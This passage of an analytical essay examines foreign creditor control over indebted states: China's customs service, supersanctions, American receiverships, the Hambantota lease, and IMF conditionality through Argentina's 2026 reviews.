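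In October 1911 a revolution broke out, and many provinces with customs houses declared independence. The new Inspector General, Francis Aglen, agreed with the foreign powers and a desperate government in Beijing that the service would stay united. It would also collect the duties itself, hold the money and pay the foreign loans from it, a step Lay had lost his job partly for threatening to take.

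The service was still legally a Chinese government department and Aglen a Chinese official. But he wrote that the service, once purely Chinese, was now "an imperium in imperio", a state within a state, "resting in the last resort not on the Government but on the foreign powers". Under Hart, the government could have dismissed every foreigner in the service and kept the revenue, because it was already in Chinese banks. After 1911 Aglen held the money, and a weak government in Beijing depended partly on what he passed on after paying the creditors.

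This gave him some influence over which Chinese government survived. Aglen helped finance President Yuan Shikai, and after Yuan's death in 1916 he kept dealing with Beijing, although its authority barely reached the provinces. When Sun Yat-sen's government in Canton demanded a share of the revenue, the foreign powers refused and in December 1923 sent warships to the city. Aglen also declined to recruit or promote Chinese staff to senior posts. Hart could say that too few candidates were qualified, but this was no longer true by the 1910s.

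In 1927 the Beijing government dismissed Aglen after he refused to collect a new surtax. No foreign power used force to restore him. Two years later the Nationalists, who now controlled most of China, passed over the British Foreign Office's preferred candidate and appointed Frederick Maze, Hart's nephew, who had got on well with them. China regained the right to set its own tariffs at about the same time. The government could reclaim the service by changing its head, partly because the service had always been Chinese in law and partly because Britain was weaker after the First World War and less willing to use force in Asia.

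After Japan invaded in 1937, Maze ignored orders to move his headquarters to the wartime capital, Chongqing, and ran the service from occupied Shanghai. He appointed a Japanese commissioner there at Japan's demand. He wanted to keep the service intact and the bondholders paid. The regime Japan had installed dismissed him after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The last foreign Inspector General, an American, resigned in Taiwan in 1950.

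### How often governments punished default

Cases like the Ottoman one were more common than economists used to think. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, counted 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. In 12 of them (28%), foreign governments used or threatened military force, or foreigners took over part of the country's finances, measures the paper calls supersanctions. In another six, private creditors took assets such as railways or land, which brings the total to 18, or 42%. In an earlier version of the study, *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?* (2004), they found that across 78 countries and colonies, the chance of any kind of foreign intervention in a given year was 6.2% overall, but nearly a third for a country in default.

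Venezuela is the best-known case of open force. In 1902 its government ignored foreign claims for property damage and unpaid debts. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports and seized customs houses, and Germany shelled a fort. President Castro gave way in February 1903. An international tribunal at The Hague then ruled that the three blockading countries should be paid before other creditor countries from the money Venezuela had set aside.

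Mitchener and Weidenmier measured the effect of supersanctions by how far a country's bond yield (yearly interest divided by market price) exceeded that of British government bonds, which investors considered nearly riskless. This gap shrank by about 800 basis points (8 percentage points), or 80%, after a supersanction. Because risk was falling in many countries at the time, they also subtracted the gap for Chile, which paid its debts throughout. With this adjustment, the decline was smaller but still statistically significant.

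They also estimated the chance of default that investors had in mind when they bought new bonds. Suppose investors care only about the average return, and expect to lose everything if the government defaults. They will buy if

R × (1 − p) − 100 × p ≥ R_UK

R is the bond's return in per cent, R_UK is the return on British bonds and p is the chance of default. If R is 8 and R_UK is 3, the two sides are equal when p is 5/108, or 4.6%. The average estimated chance of default for five countries fell from 4.3% before the supersanction to 1.6% after it. It fell most in Egypt (under British control from 1882), Greece and the Ottoman Empire, where foreigners ran finances for many years. Of the five, only these three raised large new sums in London afterwards. The estimate for Nicaragua rose slightly.

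Mitchener and Weidenmier acknowledge that their study cannot show what these countries would have done without foreign pressure. They think reform was unlikely, since the countries were in default for 47% of the earlier period and almost none of the later one. But creditor governments tended to act where they had strategic interests, so the sanctioned countries may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their bonds. Part of the fall in yields would have followed any settlement, because bonds in default trade at very low prices. The Ottoman decree reduced the debt and installed the council at the same time, so the bond market's reaction doesn't separate their effects.

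Countries that handed assets to private creditors offer a partial comparison. Three of the six defaulted again within ten years. Two of these, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic (then usually called Santo Domingo), paid reliably once the United States had intervened or threatened to.

### American customs receiverships

In the first three decades of the twentieth century, American officials took over revenue services in eight Latin American countries and Liberia, in arrangements known as receiverships. The local government normally kept the power to set tax rates, while the Americans controlled collection. Some governments invited them. Peru's president, Augusto Leguía, told the American embassy that he hoped to put an American in charge of every branch of his administration. Ecuador's military rulers wanted American recognition and got it after appointing an American to run their customs.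 Bolivia gave in after the US secretary of state warned that its credit would otherwise collapse. Gulati, reviewing a book by the economic historian Noel Maurer, notes that bonds from the region often named senior American officials as judges of any dispute and made receivership the remedy for non-payment.

The first American customs receivership in the Caribbean was in the Dominican Republic, which was then in a long civil war. Under an agreement of January 1905, American officials would run the customs houses, use up to 55% of the revenue for debt payments and give the rest to the government. The government could not borrow or change its tariff without American approval. The US Senate rejected the agreement, but President Theodore Roosevelt put the receivership in place without a treaty. The Americans found the 150-mile border with Haiti unguarded, so they formed a mounted force of 118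 Dominicans under five American commanders. They also bought four armed patrol boats.

Dominican customs revenue rose, and the arrangement seemed to succeed at little cost. Arroyo and Maurer (2013), in *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities*, attribute the increase not to better administration but to rebels no longer capturing customs houses to finance themselves once Americans worked there and American gunboats patrolled the coast. The rebels found other money in the countryside. By 1912 the country was in civil war again, and a full American occupation followed in 1916.

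Arroyo and Maurer compared the eight Latin American countries with others in the region that never had a receivership, controlling for trade prices and for lasting differences between countries, and found that revenue fell under the receiverships. Their later paper, *When Interventions Fail* (2021), examines American interventions between 1900 and 1929 and finds that customs revenue per person dropped by about 17% in an intervention's first year. This estimate covers troop deployments as well as civilian control of the customs, though they report that the results hold for civilian control alone.

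The United States may have intervened because revenue was about to collapse. To account for this possibility, Abad and Maurer predicted interventions from each country's sailing distance to Hamburg, because American officials feared German influence. The Panama Canal shortened that distance for countries on the Pacific. Revenue still fell in this version, but the estimated drop of about three quarters is too large to believe, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

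The histories suggest how a few outsiders could make collection worse. In Peru, the economics professor who ran the customs found that his staff routinely disobeyed him, and someone threatened him with violence when he insisted that they obey. In Cuba, the American governor handed out government jobs to keep rival parties quiet, much as his predecessors had. Arroyo and Maurer conclude that the Americans disrupted informal arrangements that had partly worked, without replacing them with anything effective. The Ottoman and Chinese services may have done better because they had decades to recruit and train staff of their own.

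These results are compatible with Mitchener and Weidenmier's. Their evidence on new bonds came mostly from countries under European control, and lenders can gain from a receivership even if revenue falls. For example, if a government owes 30 a year in debt payments and its revenue falls from 100 to 83, a receiver who pays creditors first still gives them their 30, while the government's share falls from 70 to 53. A ban on new borrowing protects creditors further.

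Abad and Maurer doubt that collecting debts was the purpose. American administrations often arranged debt relief for these countries, and at least three times encouraged them to default. Abad and Maurer think the main aim was to keep Germany from gaining a foothold. By that measure the policy may have worked, although it's hard to know what Germany would otherwise have done.

Ecuador's new constitution removed the American collector's authority in 1929, and the American presence in Peru ended with Leguía's overthrow in 1930. American officials kept control of Dominican finances until 1941 and Haitian revenue until 1947, long after the Marines had left both countries. According to Arroyo and Maurer, most governments under receivership could have ended it without facing an invasion.

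Lenders also had a cheaper way to collect. For a 1926 loan, Honduras imposed a 3% tax on its exports, which exporters paid by buying special stamps from the National City Bank of New York. The United States agreed to refuse Honduran goods whose exporters had not paid the tax, so the bank could collect the money without sending anyone to Honduras.

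## Chinese lending abroad and the charge of debt-trap diplomacy

In December 2017 Sri Lanka leased Hambantota, a loss-making port on its southern coast, to a company controlled by the Chinese state for 99 years. A Chinese state bank had lent the money to build it. Many observers saw a return of nineteenth-century creditor control, this time over a port rather than customs houses. The Indian strategist Chellaney (2017) wrote that in exchange for building infrastructure China demanded "favorable access to their natural assets, from mineral resources to ports". In October 2018 Mike Pence, the American vice president, said in a speech reported by NPR that Hambantota might soon become "a forward military base for China's growing blue-water navy".

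The charge of "debt-trap diplomacy" is that China lends to governments knowing they cannot repay, in order to take strategic assets or political concessions when they default. It combines claims about intent (the lender wants the default), seizure (the lender takes the asset) and influence (the debtor obeys the lender). Each can be true without the others. A bank that lends carelessly can end up with a port it did not seek, and a lender can win political favours without taking any assets.

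### Who wanted the port at Hambantota

D. A. Rajapaksa, the local member of parliament, suggested a deep-water harbour at Hambantota in the 1970s. His son Mahinda took up the idea as ports minister and then as president from 2005. *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' Is a Myth* (Brautigam and Rithmire, 2021) reports that Canada's aid agency paid the engineering firm SNC-Lavalin for a study, finished in 2003, which found the port feasible. A Danish firm, Ramboll, also found it feasible in 2006 but advised starting with oil, cars and grain and adding containers once the port earned money.

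India and the United States declined to finance Sri Lanka's Hambantota port. China Harbour, a state construction company already working in the district after the 2004 tsunami, lobbied hard for the contract, and the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) lent $307 million in 2007. President Mahinda Rajapaksa opened the port in 2010. The consultancy Ramboll had advised waiting for the port to earn enough revenue before expanding it, but in 2012 he borrowed another $757 million for a container port. Traffic fell from 335 ships in 2014 to 230 in 2017.

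Jones and Hameiri (2020), in *Debunking the Myth of 'Debt-trap Diplomacy'*, argue that Sri Lankan politicians drove the port project, but they also report that the Chinese contractor, China Harbour, offered free feasibility studies, exaggerated the benefits and helped turn a modest plan for a fishing harbour into a huge one. The company allegedly passed at least $7.6 million to Rajapaksa's associates for his 2015 election campaign. A construction firm profits from building, so it has reason to do all this whether or not anyone in Beijing wants the port.

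### Whom Sri Lanka owed, and what the lease paid for

*Evolution of Chinese Lending to Sri Lanka Since the mid-2000s* (Moramudali and Panduwawala, 2022) uses loan agreements and government records to work out who held the Sri Lankan government's foreign debt.

| Creditor | 2006 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank and Asian Development Bank | 47% | 23% | 25% |
| Japan | 28% | 11% | 9% |
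| China | 1% | 16% | 20% |
| International bondholders | none | 28% | 36% |

Jones and Hameiri put China's share at only 9% for 2016, but they leave out loans on the books of state companies, including the main port loans, which were then on the books of the ports authority. The higher figure is therefore better. China also received 25% of the government's foreign debt payments in 2016, slightly more than bondholders did, so Chinese lending was not a trivial burden. But the port loans accounted for only 3.2% of payments that year and 2.4% in 2017, and Sri Lanka was paying them on time.

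The government's immediate worry was a shortage of dollars, with two bonds worth $1.5 billion due in 2019. In 2016 it turned to the International Monetary Fund, which wanted state companies to cut their losses, and looked for a company to lease the port. Japanese and Indian firms were not interested. The prime minister asked President Xi Jinping for financial aid or a Chinese majority stake. Xi refused but promised to help find an investor. The only bidders were two Chinese companies, China Harbour and China Merchants Port.

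China Merchants Port paid $974 million for 85% of the company that runs the port, and the ports authority kept the other 15% and ownership of the land. The money went into a Treasury account at the central bank, and the government drew on it in 2018 and 2019 to cover foreign payments, including debt. Sri Lanka still owed China Eximbank about $805 million for the port in 2021, and the Treasury took over the payments. None of the loan agreements made the port collateral.

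So there was no default, no cancelled debt and no foreclosure. *How China Got Sri Lanka to Cough Up a Port*, the 2018 New York Times investigation that made the case famous, reported that the deal erased roughly $1 billion of debt, but the loan records contradict this. Its other findings hold up better. Sri Lankan officials told the newspaper that the port's strategic and intelligence uses had been part of the negotiations from the start. They also said that when they wanted the debt off their books, China kept asking for equity and would not ease the terms.

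The records partly support this. In September 2014 the Sri Lankan Treasury asked China Eximbank for longer repayment periods and a cut in the interest rate on the first loan from 6.3% to 2%. An election interrupted the talks, and the bank never restructured the loans. The draft deal of 2014 would have given Chinese companies 65% of a container terminal for 35 years. Two years later, as its reserves fell, Sri Lanka agreed to give up 85% of the whole port, plus 800 hectares of industrial land, for 99 years. It received much more money, but a seller with other bidders would probably not have agreed to 99 years.

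The economist Muttukrishna Sarvananthan makes the critics' best reply in Daily FT's *Chinese lending to Sri Lanka* (2023). He concedes that there was neither a legal seizure nor a swap of debt for equity, but calls the lending "quasi-predatory". He says China Eximbank did not check whether the port could make money or whether the ports authority could repay, while Chinese companies lobbied politicians for contracts. He also accuses the bank of raising the rate from 2% to 6.3% after signing, but the rate was already about 6% at signing. It floated at 0.9 points above LIBOR, the rate at which London banks lent to each other, and would have fallen to about 2% in 2009 if the bank had not asked for new terms in 2008. Sri Lanka chose the fixed rate from two options, both more expensive than the original formula, and its finance ministry wrote that finding another lender was "not an option".

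Under the working test applied to Argentina, the lease itself does not count as Chinese control. Sri Lanka would probably have refused it in better times, but refusing risked a default to bondholders, a penalty China had not threatened and could not withdraw. China Merchants Port had the bargaining advantage that any buyer has over a desperate seller.

### Whether lenders wanted their borrowers to fail

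Chinese lenders have lost a good deal of money, which would be strange if the loans were part of a strategy. Sinosure, the state insurer of Chinese business abroad, wrote off $1 billion on a railway between Djibouti and Addis Ababa, and its chief economist called the checks made beforehand "downright inadequate". Fulcrum (2021), a Singapore-based commentary site, attributes some loans for doubtful railways in Laos to the Chinese practice of grouping them with profitable hydropower projects.

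The most damaging evidence about China's intent comes from Malaysia. In 2016 Prime Minister Najib Razak needed to cover losses at 1MDB, a state fund that he and his associates had looted. His envoys offered Chinese state companies overpriced contracts for a railway and two pipelines, and the companies would use part of the money to pay the fund's debts. Jones and Hameiri cite leaked minutes recording that participants need not "waste time studying the actual project financials", because Malaysia's government backed the deal. If the minutes are genuine, Chinese officials knew that the projects might not pay for themselves. They seem to have been rescuing a friendly prime minister, in a bargain much like those Robinson described with local collaborators, and the lenders insisted on a state guarantee. Najib lost the 2018 election. His successor suspended the projects, then went ahead with the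 railway at a lower price.

The nearest thing to a debt-driven seizure is also in Laos, which owed China about half of its foreign public debt. In 2021 its government gave a company majority-owned by China Southern Power Grid a 25-year concession to run the high-voltage electricity network. The two governments have not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese creditors demanded the concession or Laos offered it in return for cash and leniency on its debt. Brautigam and Rithmire wrote in 2021 that Chinese banks had never seized an asset from any country, which is true if seizure means legal foreclosure.

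### What the contracts secure

Lenders who expect to be repaid use the contract to protect repayment. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) analysed 100 contracts, worth $36.6 billion, that Chinese state lenders signed with governments in 24 developing countries between 2000 and 2020. Many barred the borrower from revealing the terms, and some from revealing that the loan existed. Other creditors then cannot tell how much a country owes or who will be paid first.

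Nearly three quarters of the contracts kept the debt out of joint renegotiation with other creditors, such as the Paris Club, a group of mainly Western lending governments. The Hambantota loans had such a clause, under which Sri Lanka "shall not seek from the Lender any kind of comparable terms" to those it agreed with others. Courts in the main financial centres would probably not enforce the clause, but it helps a lender insist on separate talks.

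A cross-default clause lets a lender demand full repayment at once if the borrower defaults on somebody else's loan. Such clauses are common in commercial lending, and the Hambantota agreements included a version. When Sri Lanka suspended most foreign debt payments on 12 April 2022, the suspension also counted as a default on the port loans. The sampled contracts from China Development Bank, the other big state lender, went further by making a break in diplomatic relations with China an event of default, and about half of them also covered actions against the interests of Chinese entities generally. Governments that borrowed on these terms would face a large bill if they recognised Taiwan.

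Chinese lenders usually take cash as collateral. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) found that collateral backed almost half of China's lending to governments and their companies in poorer countries, about $420 billion across 57 countries. Lenders rarely took the railway or dam they had financed as security. They preferred income the borrower already had, and over 60% of the secured loans drew on exports unrelated to the project, such as oil or copper, according to a summary of the paper by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

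Under an oil-backed loan of this kind, a state oil company generally sells crude to a Chinese buyer, who pays into an account at the lending bank in China. The bank deducts each instalment from the account, and the borrower needs the bank's consent to let the balance fall below a set minimum. In low-income commodity exporters, these balances average more than 20% of a year's payments to all foreign creditors, according to *Out of public sight, China’s state-backed lenders secure priority repayment*, by AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary. At that average, a country that owes its foreign creditors $1 billion a year would have over $200 million in China, out of reach when its own reserves run out.

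This arrangement gives the lender one of the powers the Ottoman Public Debt Administration had, first claim on a stream of state revenue, without a foreign staff or a public decree. It protects repayment well, but it leaves the government less able to choose whom to pay in a crisis. The lender has no say over the rest of the budget.

### Repayments, rescue loans and Zambia

Many of the loans made in the 2010s are now due. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, estimated in *Peak Repayment* (2025) that developing countries would owe China about $35 billion in payments in 2025, $22 billion of it from 75 of the poorest. Many of them now repay China more than they receive in new loans.

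China has meanwhile lent to borrowers who could not otherwise keep up with their debt payments. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks and colleagues, 2023) counts about $240 billion of rescue loans to 22 countries between 2000 and 2021. About $170 billion came through swap lines from China's central bank. The average rescue loan carried interest of around 5% a year, compared with 2% for a typical IMF loan. Most of the lending went to countries that owed Chinese banks a great deal, so China was also protecting its own banks, as the Federal Reserve protected American ones in 2008. Sri Lanka had a swap line worth about $1.5 billion, but could use it only while its reserves covered three months of imports, which they no longer did by 2022.

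When rescue loans are not enough, China tends to postpone repayment and seldom forgives principal. Horn, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch found 84 defaults and restructurings involving Chinese loans in 39 developing countries between 2000 and 2021. Nearly all the restructurings were postponements. Zambia stopped paying its bondholders in November 2020 and did not agree terms with its official creditors, led by China and France, until June 2023. They postponed $6.3 billion of debt, about $4.1 billion of it owed to China Eximbank, until as late as 2043, with interest at 1% until 2037. Chinese lenders did not take a mine or a power station. The slow talks hurt Zambia by leaving it without a settlement for more than two years, but a creditor laying a trap would hardly have accepted such a low rate.

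### Influence without seizure

Sri Lanka offers some evidence that Chinese money gave China political influence. Maithripala Sirisena, who defeated Rajapaksa in 2015 after a campaign critical of Chinese projects, suspended construction of Colombo Port City, a large Chinese investment. By 2016 his government was short of foreign currency, so it renegotiated the agreement and let the work resume. In August 2022, four months after the default, the Chinese military tracking ship *Yuan Wang 5* docked at Hambantota. Sri Lanka had asked China to postpone the visit because India objected, but then gave way. Jones and Hameiri had written in 2020 that Chinese navy vessels could not use the port. The visit weakens that claim, though a week-long port call is far from a base. From January 2024 Sri Lanka barred foreign research ships for a year, which pleased India. By then China Eximbank had agreed in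 outline to reschedule its loans.

China did not threaten force in any of these cases, and governments have refused it without suffering much harm. Tanzania cancelled a $10 billion port, Nepal cancelled two dams, and Myanmar cut the cost of a port at Kyaukpyu from $7.3 billion to $1.3 billion.

Votes at the United Nations are harder to interpret. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), by Axel Dreher, Andreas Fuchs and colleagues, found that China's grants and cheap loans in Africa went disproportionately to governments that voted with China and did not recognise Taiwan, while its ordinary commercial loans followed business interests. The money most closely tied to politics was therefore the kind that creates the least debt. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Pakistan, a heavy borrower from China, voted with the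 majority, but so did Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which do not need Chinese loans.

Nine governments moved their recognition from Taiwan to China between 2017 and January 2024, among them Panama, the Solomon Islands and Nauru. Most hoped for new money and trade, and few owed China much beforehand. Honduras owed about $600 million to Taiwan when it switched in March 2023, hoping that China would provide more money. Its foreign minister said that it had asked Taiwan for easier terms and more aid without success.

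## IMF loan conditions and how far governments comply

A government that is short of dollars and can't borrow from bondholders or foreign banks can still turn to the International Monetary Fund, which lends money supplied by its member governments. In return the IMF now asks for changes in economic policy, a practice known as conditionality. But when France borrowed from the IMF in March 1947, it had to agree only to a repayment schedule, and the typical stand-by loan of 1952 ran for six months without policy conditions, according to the IMF.

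### How a programme works

*The IMF Approach to Economic Stabilization* (Mussa and Savastano, 2000), written by two IMF economists, describes how the Fund and a government agree on a loan. A finance ministry asks for help, and IMF staff draft a plan that estimates how many dollars the country lacks and which policies would close the gap. A mission then negotiates with the government, which usually wants smaller spending cuts and slower reforms than the staff propose. The government sets out the agreed plan in a letter of intent, its formal request for the loan. The IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent all the member governments, votes on the request. When Mussa and Savastano wrote, the Board had never turned down a programme that the Fund's management recommended.

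The Fund pays out the loan in stages, called tranches, usually over one to four years, and attaches three main kinds of condition.

- Prior actions are steps a government must take before the Board votes, such as abolishing a control on foreign exchange.
- Performance criteria are targets it must meet by fixed dates, often every quarter. Most are numbers, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit or a minimum level of foreign reserves.
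- Structural benchmarks are reforms, such as a new tax law. Missing one does not stop the money automatically, but staff take it into account at the next review.

Until 2009 the Fund also made some reforms binding loan conditions, called structural performance criteria. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018) lists their abolition among the main changes of the decade.

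IMF staff hold periodic reviews, and each tranche depends on passing one. According to the IMF, if a government has missed a performance criterion, the Board can grant a waiver when it thinks the programme will still succeed, for instance because the miss was minor or the government is already correcting it. Without a waiver, payments stop until the two sides agree on new terms, which sometimes never happens.

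### Three meanings of compliance

A government can comply with an IMF loan by completing the programme (passing the reviews and drawing the loan), by meeting the conditions it signed, or by keeping the policy after the last payment. A government with enough waivers can complete a programme without meeting many of its conditions, while one whose exports recover may do everything it promised and leave half the loan undrawn.

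Most researchers measure whether programmes were completed, because completion leaves the clearest record. In his 1995 work, the British development economist Tony Killick used the share of the loan that a government drew, and studies of this kind typically treat anything below 75% as a sign of failure. Mussa and Savastano also calculated the shares drawn. *Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) used the dates of reviews instead. It counted an interruption if a review finished more than 90 days late under a stand-by loan or 180 days late under a longer one, or never finished. Their *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap* (2022) extended the count to 2015. The IMF (2019) instead asked its staff whether programmes had achieved their objectives.

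| Study | Programmes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mussa and Savastano | 615, from 1973 to 1997 | 35% of loans fully drawn, 37% less than half drawn |
| Reinsberg and colleagues, 2021 | 668, from 1980 to 2009 | 56% interrupted, 36% never resumed |
| Reinsberg and colleagues, 2022 | 763, from 1980 to 2015 | 67% interrupted, 38% never resumed |
| IMF | 133, from 2011 to 2017 | about 75% successful or partly successful |

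The two studies by Reinsberg and colleagues can't have counted interruptions in the same way, since the later one has 95 more programmes but 141 more interruptions. They agree much better on the share of programmes that stopped for good, so "somewhat over a third" is the safer figure. The IMF's result is more favourable partly because its "partly successful" category is broad and the Fund was judging its own work. The Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF's 2025 conditionality review* (2025), from a group that campaigns for changes at the Fund, calls the measure vague. Counting undrawn loans as failures overstates failure a little, since some countries recovered quickly and did not need the money, though Mussa and Savastano thought such cases were few.

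There is less evidence on whether governments met individual conditions. Since 2002 the Fund has recorded its staff's judgment of whether each condition was met, but the records have gaps and errors. Its evaluation office reported in 2007 that governments met about half of the structural conditions on time, and that meeting them was only weakly related to later progress on reform. In 2016 Alexander Kentikelenis, Thomas Stubbs and Lawrence King published a much larger dataset of 55,465 conditions from loans to 131 countries between 1985 and 2014. It is a better measure of what the Fund demanded than of whether governments complied. The Fund had promised in 2000 to keep structural conditions to a minimum, but the data show little change. A second effort after 2009 reduced them only temporarily.

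Whether a policy lasts depends on its type. A government can raise spending again the year after a programme ends, but taking back a company it has sold can mean years in court. Reinsberg and colleagues note that governments seldom reverse structural reforms, which may be why many resist them beforehand. Countries that borrowed from the Fund between 1980 and 2015 had six programmes each on average, and only 10% of programmes went to first-time borrowers. Countries may return because the policies did not last, but also because of bad luck or falling export prices. In 2002 the Fund's evaluators compared repeat borrowers with occasional ones. Under multiyear loans, repeat borrowers improved their public budgets by an average of 1.4% of output a year and occasional borrowers by 2.4%, but the IMF reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

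### Too many conditions

Governments borrow from the IMF because they are in trouble, often after delaying for too long. Their economies would probably do worse than other countries' with or without a loan, and many would recover somewhat from the worst year anyway. Comparing them with countries that didn't borrow therefore makes the IMF look harmful, and comparing them with their own crisis year makes it look helpful. Research on loan conditions has a similar problem. If IMF staff set more conditions for governments they distrust, programmes with more conditions will fail more often even if the conditions do no damage.

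Reinsberg and colleagues tried to get around this by using the average number of conditions in other programmes that the same IMF regional department started in the same year. Kenya's determination to reform has no obvious effect on what the Fund asks of Malawi, so the part of Kenya's list of conditions that follows the regional pattern should be unrelated to Kenya's politics. They estimated that the chance of an interruption rises from 40% with no binding structural conditions to 89% with 43, the maximum in the sample, which hardly any programme reached. The number of budget and monetary targets made no detectable difference. The method could mislead if a regional crisis both lengthened the lists and interrupted the programmes, although they controlled for some shared shocks such as US interest rates.

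Interviews with IMF staff suggest that lists of loan conditions grow because a regional department drafts the programme, other departments add the reforms they care about, and nobody's career suffers much if the programme later fails. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions. The Fund's official historian wrote that "nobody expected Indonesia to fulfill all 117 of these promises". Governments may sign such lists because they expect waivers, so missing a condition is not always defiance. The IMF acknowledged in its 2005 review that staff were still using waivers to give governments leeway after they had missed conditions.

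### Why the Fund enforces its terms weakly

One explanation is domestic politics. Marco Mecagni, an IMF economist, studied all 51 interruptions in 36 programmes for poor countries between 1986 and 1994. In 33 cases the government had failed to carry out agreed policies, mostly because of political events and economic shocks. In ten the government itself had broken down, and in eight the government and the IMF disagreed about what to do next. Kenya's government shelved a tax bill in 2024 after riots, according to GlobalCapital's *Ailing Tunisia refuses IMF medicine as default nears*. Fund officials say programmes work when the government "owns" them, meaning it believes in the policies. In regressions by Reinsberg and colleagues, elections and the number of politicians able to block a law did not predict which programmes failed. But no dataset measures belief, so this is weak evidence against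 the officials' claim.

The Fund also wants its loans repaid, and it has no authority to write them off. Mussa and Savastano say that members who stop paying it become "outcasts" and face dire long-term consequences. If a large debtor can pay only with new money from the Fund, staff have a reason to pass its next review. This resembles the reverse leverage that South Vietnam had over the United States.

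Other researchers argue that powerful members influence the IMF's conditions and how strictly it enforces them. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block decisions that need an 85% majority but not an ordinary loan, so its influence over lending is mostly informal. Randall Stone (2004) studied 53 African countries in the 1990s and found that the Fund suspended programmes for shorter periods when the country had ties to a rich patron, such as large American aid or a record of voting with France at the United Nations. Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen (2007) examined 206 letters of intent from 38 countries and found that governments that voted with the United States at the UN got fewer conditions, especially before elections.

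Reinsberg and colleagues found no link between UN voting and interruptions, and suggest that politics affects the terms of a loan more than their enforcement. This fits Dreher and Jensen's result, since a friendly government that starts with fewer conditions has fewer to miss. It is harder to reconcile with Stone's result, though he studied one continent and measured how long suspensions lasted, while Reinsberg and colleagues recorded whether one occurred.

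### Argentina

Argentina signed nine arrangements with the Fund between 1973 and 1997, and the one it signed in 2025 is usually counted as its 23rd. The Fund has sometimes been strict. In December 2001 it withheld about $1.3 billion because the government had missed its budget targets, and Argentina defaulted on its bonds within weeks. Argentina had the stronger bargaining position in September 2003, when it missed a $2.9 billion payment to the Fund itself and got a new agreement within days. In January 2006 President Néstor Kirchner paid off all the country's remaining debt to the Fund, about $9.5 billion, partly to be rid of its advice. His successors managed without the Fund until 2018, when President Mauricio Macri obtained the largest loan in its history. Argentina drew about $44 billion of that loan and used a new one in 2022 mainly to repay it.

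In April 2025 the IMF agreed to lend President Javier Milei's government in Argentina a further $20 billion over four years. The government missed its target for foreign reserves, so at the first review the Board granted a waiver and cut the next target by $5 billion, according to A24's *El FMI alertó por la meta de reservas*, an Argentine news report from December 2025. By then the Fund expected the government to miss the target again, and officials in Washington assumed that a second waiver would be approved with the US Treasury's support. The Treasury had also opened the swap line described earlier, and Argentina used almost $800 million of it to pay interest to the Fund.

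The IMF's Board passed the second review of Argentina's programme in May 2026, and staff agreed to the third on 27 October, calling the results "impressive". Argentina had beaten its June reserves target by about $4 billion, but only after the Fund relaxed the target, according to iProfesional's *El FMI aprobó la tercera revisión del acuerdo con Argentina* (2026). Its budget surplus before interest in the first half of the year was 6.29 trillion pesos, 8% short of the programme's 6.86 trillion. At the end of November the Board had not yet voted on the third review, and nobody outside knew what waivers it would grant, according to The Rio Times' *IMF Nears US$900 Million Payout to Argentina* (2026). A former head of the Fund's Western Hemisphere department told the newspaper that he expected the Fund to ease its demands. Argentina's next presidential election is in October 2027.

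The Fund has already used up much of its leverage over Argentina. The country had received about $15.8 billion by May, according to Veja's *Acordo abre caminho para o FMI liberar US$ 900 milhões à Argentina* (2026). That left about $4.2 billion to withhold over the remaining three years. Hindustan Times' *IMF agreement clears way for release of $900 million for Argentina* reports that Argentina, the Fund's largest debtor, owes it $7.8 billion in 2027. If the Fund stopped lending, it would risk not being repaid.

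American support and the Fund's wish to be repaid would both lead it to treat Argentina leniently, so the current programme can't show which matters more. The 2001 cut-off is weak evidence that American support does, because Argentina owed the Fund a great deal then too, but the Bush administration was unwilling to go on supporting it. The Fund may also have become more cautious about cutting Argentina off because of what followed. Ownership, meaning the government's own commitment to reform, explains Argentina's policies better than it explains the Fund's waivers. Milei wanted budget cuts before he had an IMF programme, and Argentina ran a budget surplus in 2024.

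### Whether this is informal empire

Most of Milei's programme fails the working test for control, because his government would not otherwise have refused it. In October 2026 an IMF spokeswoman advised the government to "stay the course", according to MercoPress' *The IMF urges Argentina to “stay the course” despite doubts over growth* (2026). The strongest case for control is the purchase of reserves. In 2025 the government avoided buying dollars while the peso was within its permitted band, because it feared inflation. The Fund publicly asked for more ambitious purchases, and in 2026 the central bank bought almost $16 billion. But private lenders also wanted Argentina to buy reserves, and it needed the dollars to pay its debts.

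Governments can also use the Fund as cover for policies they already want. Mussa and Savastano accept that it serves as a "scapegoat" when a government could not otherwise find enough support at home. The political scientist James Vreeland's main example is Uruguay in 1990, whose president did not urgently need the money but signed with the Fund to help push budget cuts past a hostile legislature. The IMF's involvement meant that voting no would have worse consequences for his opponents, although the president himself was not under foreign control. This is close to Robinson's bargain with collaborators, and a test that looks only at what the government wanted will miss this pressure on its opponents.

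Governments that refuse often survive it. President Kais Saied of Tunisia rejected the terms of a $1.9 billion loan in 2023, and the country went on paying its foreign debts through 2024. Reinsberg and colleagues found that when a programme broke down permanently, the country's credit rating among institutional investors fell by 1.8 points on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Temporary interruptions had no detectable effect. In monthly data for 30 countries, borrowing costs rose after an interruption, but the rise was only weakly significant and did not last. The researchers call the cycle of failed programmes, more expensive credit and new IMF loans a dependency trap. They did not test whether more expensive credit leads to new IMF loans, and the average penalty seems too small to trap many countries on its own.

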